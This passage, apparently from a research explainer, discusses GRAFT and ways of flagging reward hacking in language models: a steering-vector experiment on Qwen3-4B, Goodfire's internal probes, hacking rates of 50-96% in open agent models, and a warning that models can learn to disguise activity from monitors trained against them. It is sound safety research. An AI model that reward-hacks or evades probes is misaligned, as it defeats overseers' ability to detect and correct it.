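GRAFT needs flags that cover each important family of hacks and rarely mark honest work. The model's internal activity might supply them. An independent experiment from July 2026, which Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work, tested this with a steering vector. The researcher computed the vector as the average difference in activity between cheating and honest solutions across about 20 pairs, then used it to sort Qwen3-4B's attempts at programming problems with a known loophole.

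An early version seemed to work perfectly because the researcher had added cheating solutions from another model to speed up training. Almost any vector could separate that model's writing from Qwen's, so even one built from the difference between vampires and werewolves appeared to succeed. With that flaw removed, no vector made without true labels scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms. Even a vector fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69.

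The researcher then dropped the flags and used the vector to set the starting values of two adapters, one tilted toward cheating and the other away from it. After training, the model hacked 52.9% of the time with both adapters on and 19.5% with the cheating adapter removed. The reduction was

$$1 - \frac{0.195}{0.529} \approx 63\%$$

This result suggests that a head start for one adapter can replace some of the labels, but the control experiment weakens that interpretation. When the researcher reversed the head start, the finished model still hacked only about 22% of the time, so most of the reduction may have come from removing an adapter, whichever one had the head start. The experiment was also small, and it used LoRA adapters, which separated hacking less well than parallel branches in Ward and colleagues' tests.

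Probes may be better at flagging hacks. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and is associated with concepts such as cheating and avoiding detection. Goodfire found the signal using simple synthetic code examples. Its probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language-model monitors missed when reading the model's written reasoning. They are also fast enough to run while the model works.

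The same research points to a practical problem. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents. Its definition is broad and includes recalling a known solution from memory when the instructions forbid it. If a probe flagged all such attempts during training, the RETAIN adapter might have very little left to learn from. GRAFT needs at least two unflagged attempts in a group before that adapter can learn from any of them. With groups of 16 and attempts flagged independently, the chance of having at least two is

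$$1 - 0.96^{16} - 16 \times 0.04 \times 0.96^{15} \approx 13\%$$

at the highest rate, compared with nearly 100% at the lowest. A developer would have to use a narrower definition, larger groups or easier tasks.

Meek and colleagues built a useful probe for Qwen3.5-27B from only 24 labeled sessions. They use it only after training, and warn that capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity if they are trained against such a monitor.

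GRAFT would put less pressure on the model to evade the probe than a penalty would, since evasion earns no extra reward. But even without that pressure, a probe made before training could become outdated, because both adapters change the activity it reads. Developers could retrain it on newly labeled attempts, but they would need another way to recognize the hacks it had begun to miss.

### Response since publication

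There is no sign yet that anyone has independently replicated the work, critiqued it in detail or used GRAFT in a commercial model. In the trade press, MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026) presented reward hacking to advertisers as a cause of wasted advertising money and corrupted consumer data. The headline makes the work sound closer to Anthropic's products than it is, because none of the experiments trained a Claude model. Ward and colleagues have released their code, and each puzzle run takes only a few hours on one processor, so other researchers could repeat that experiment.
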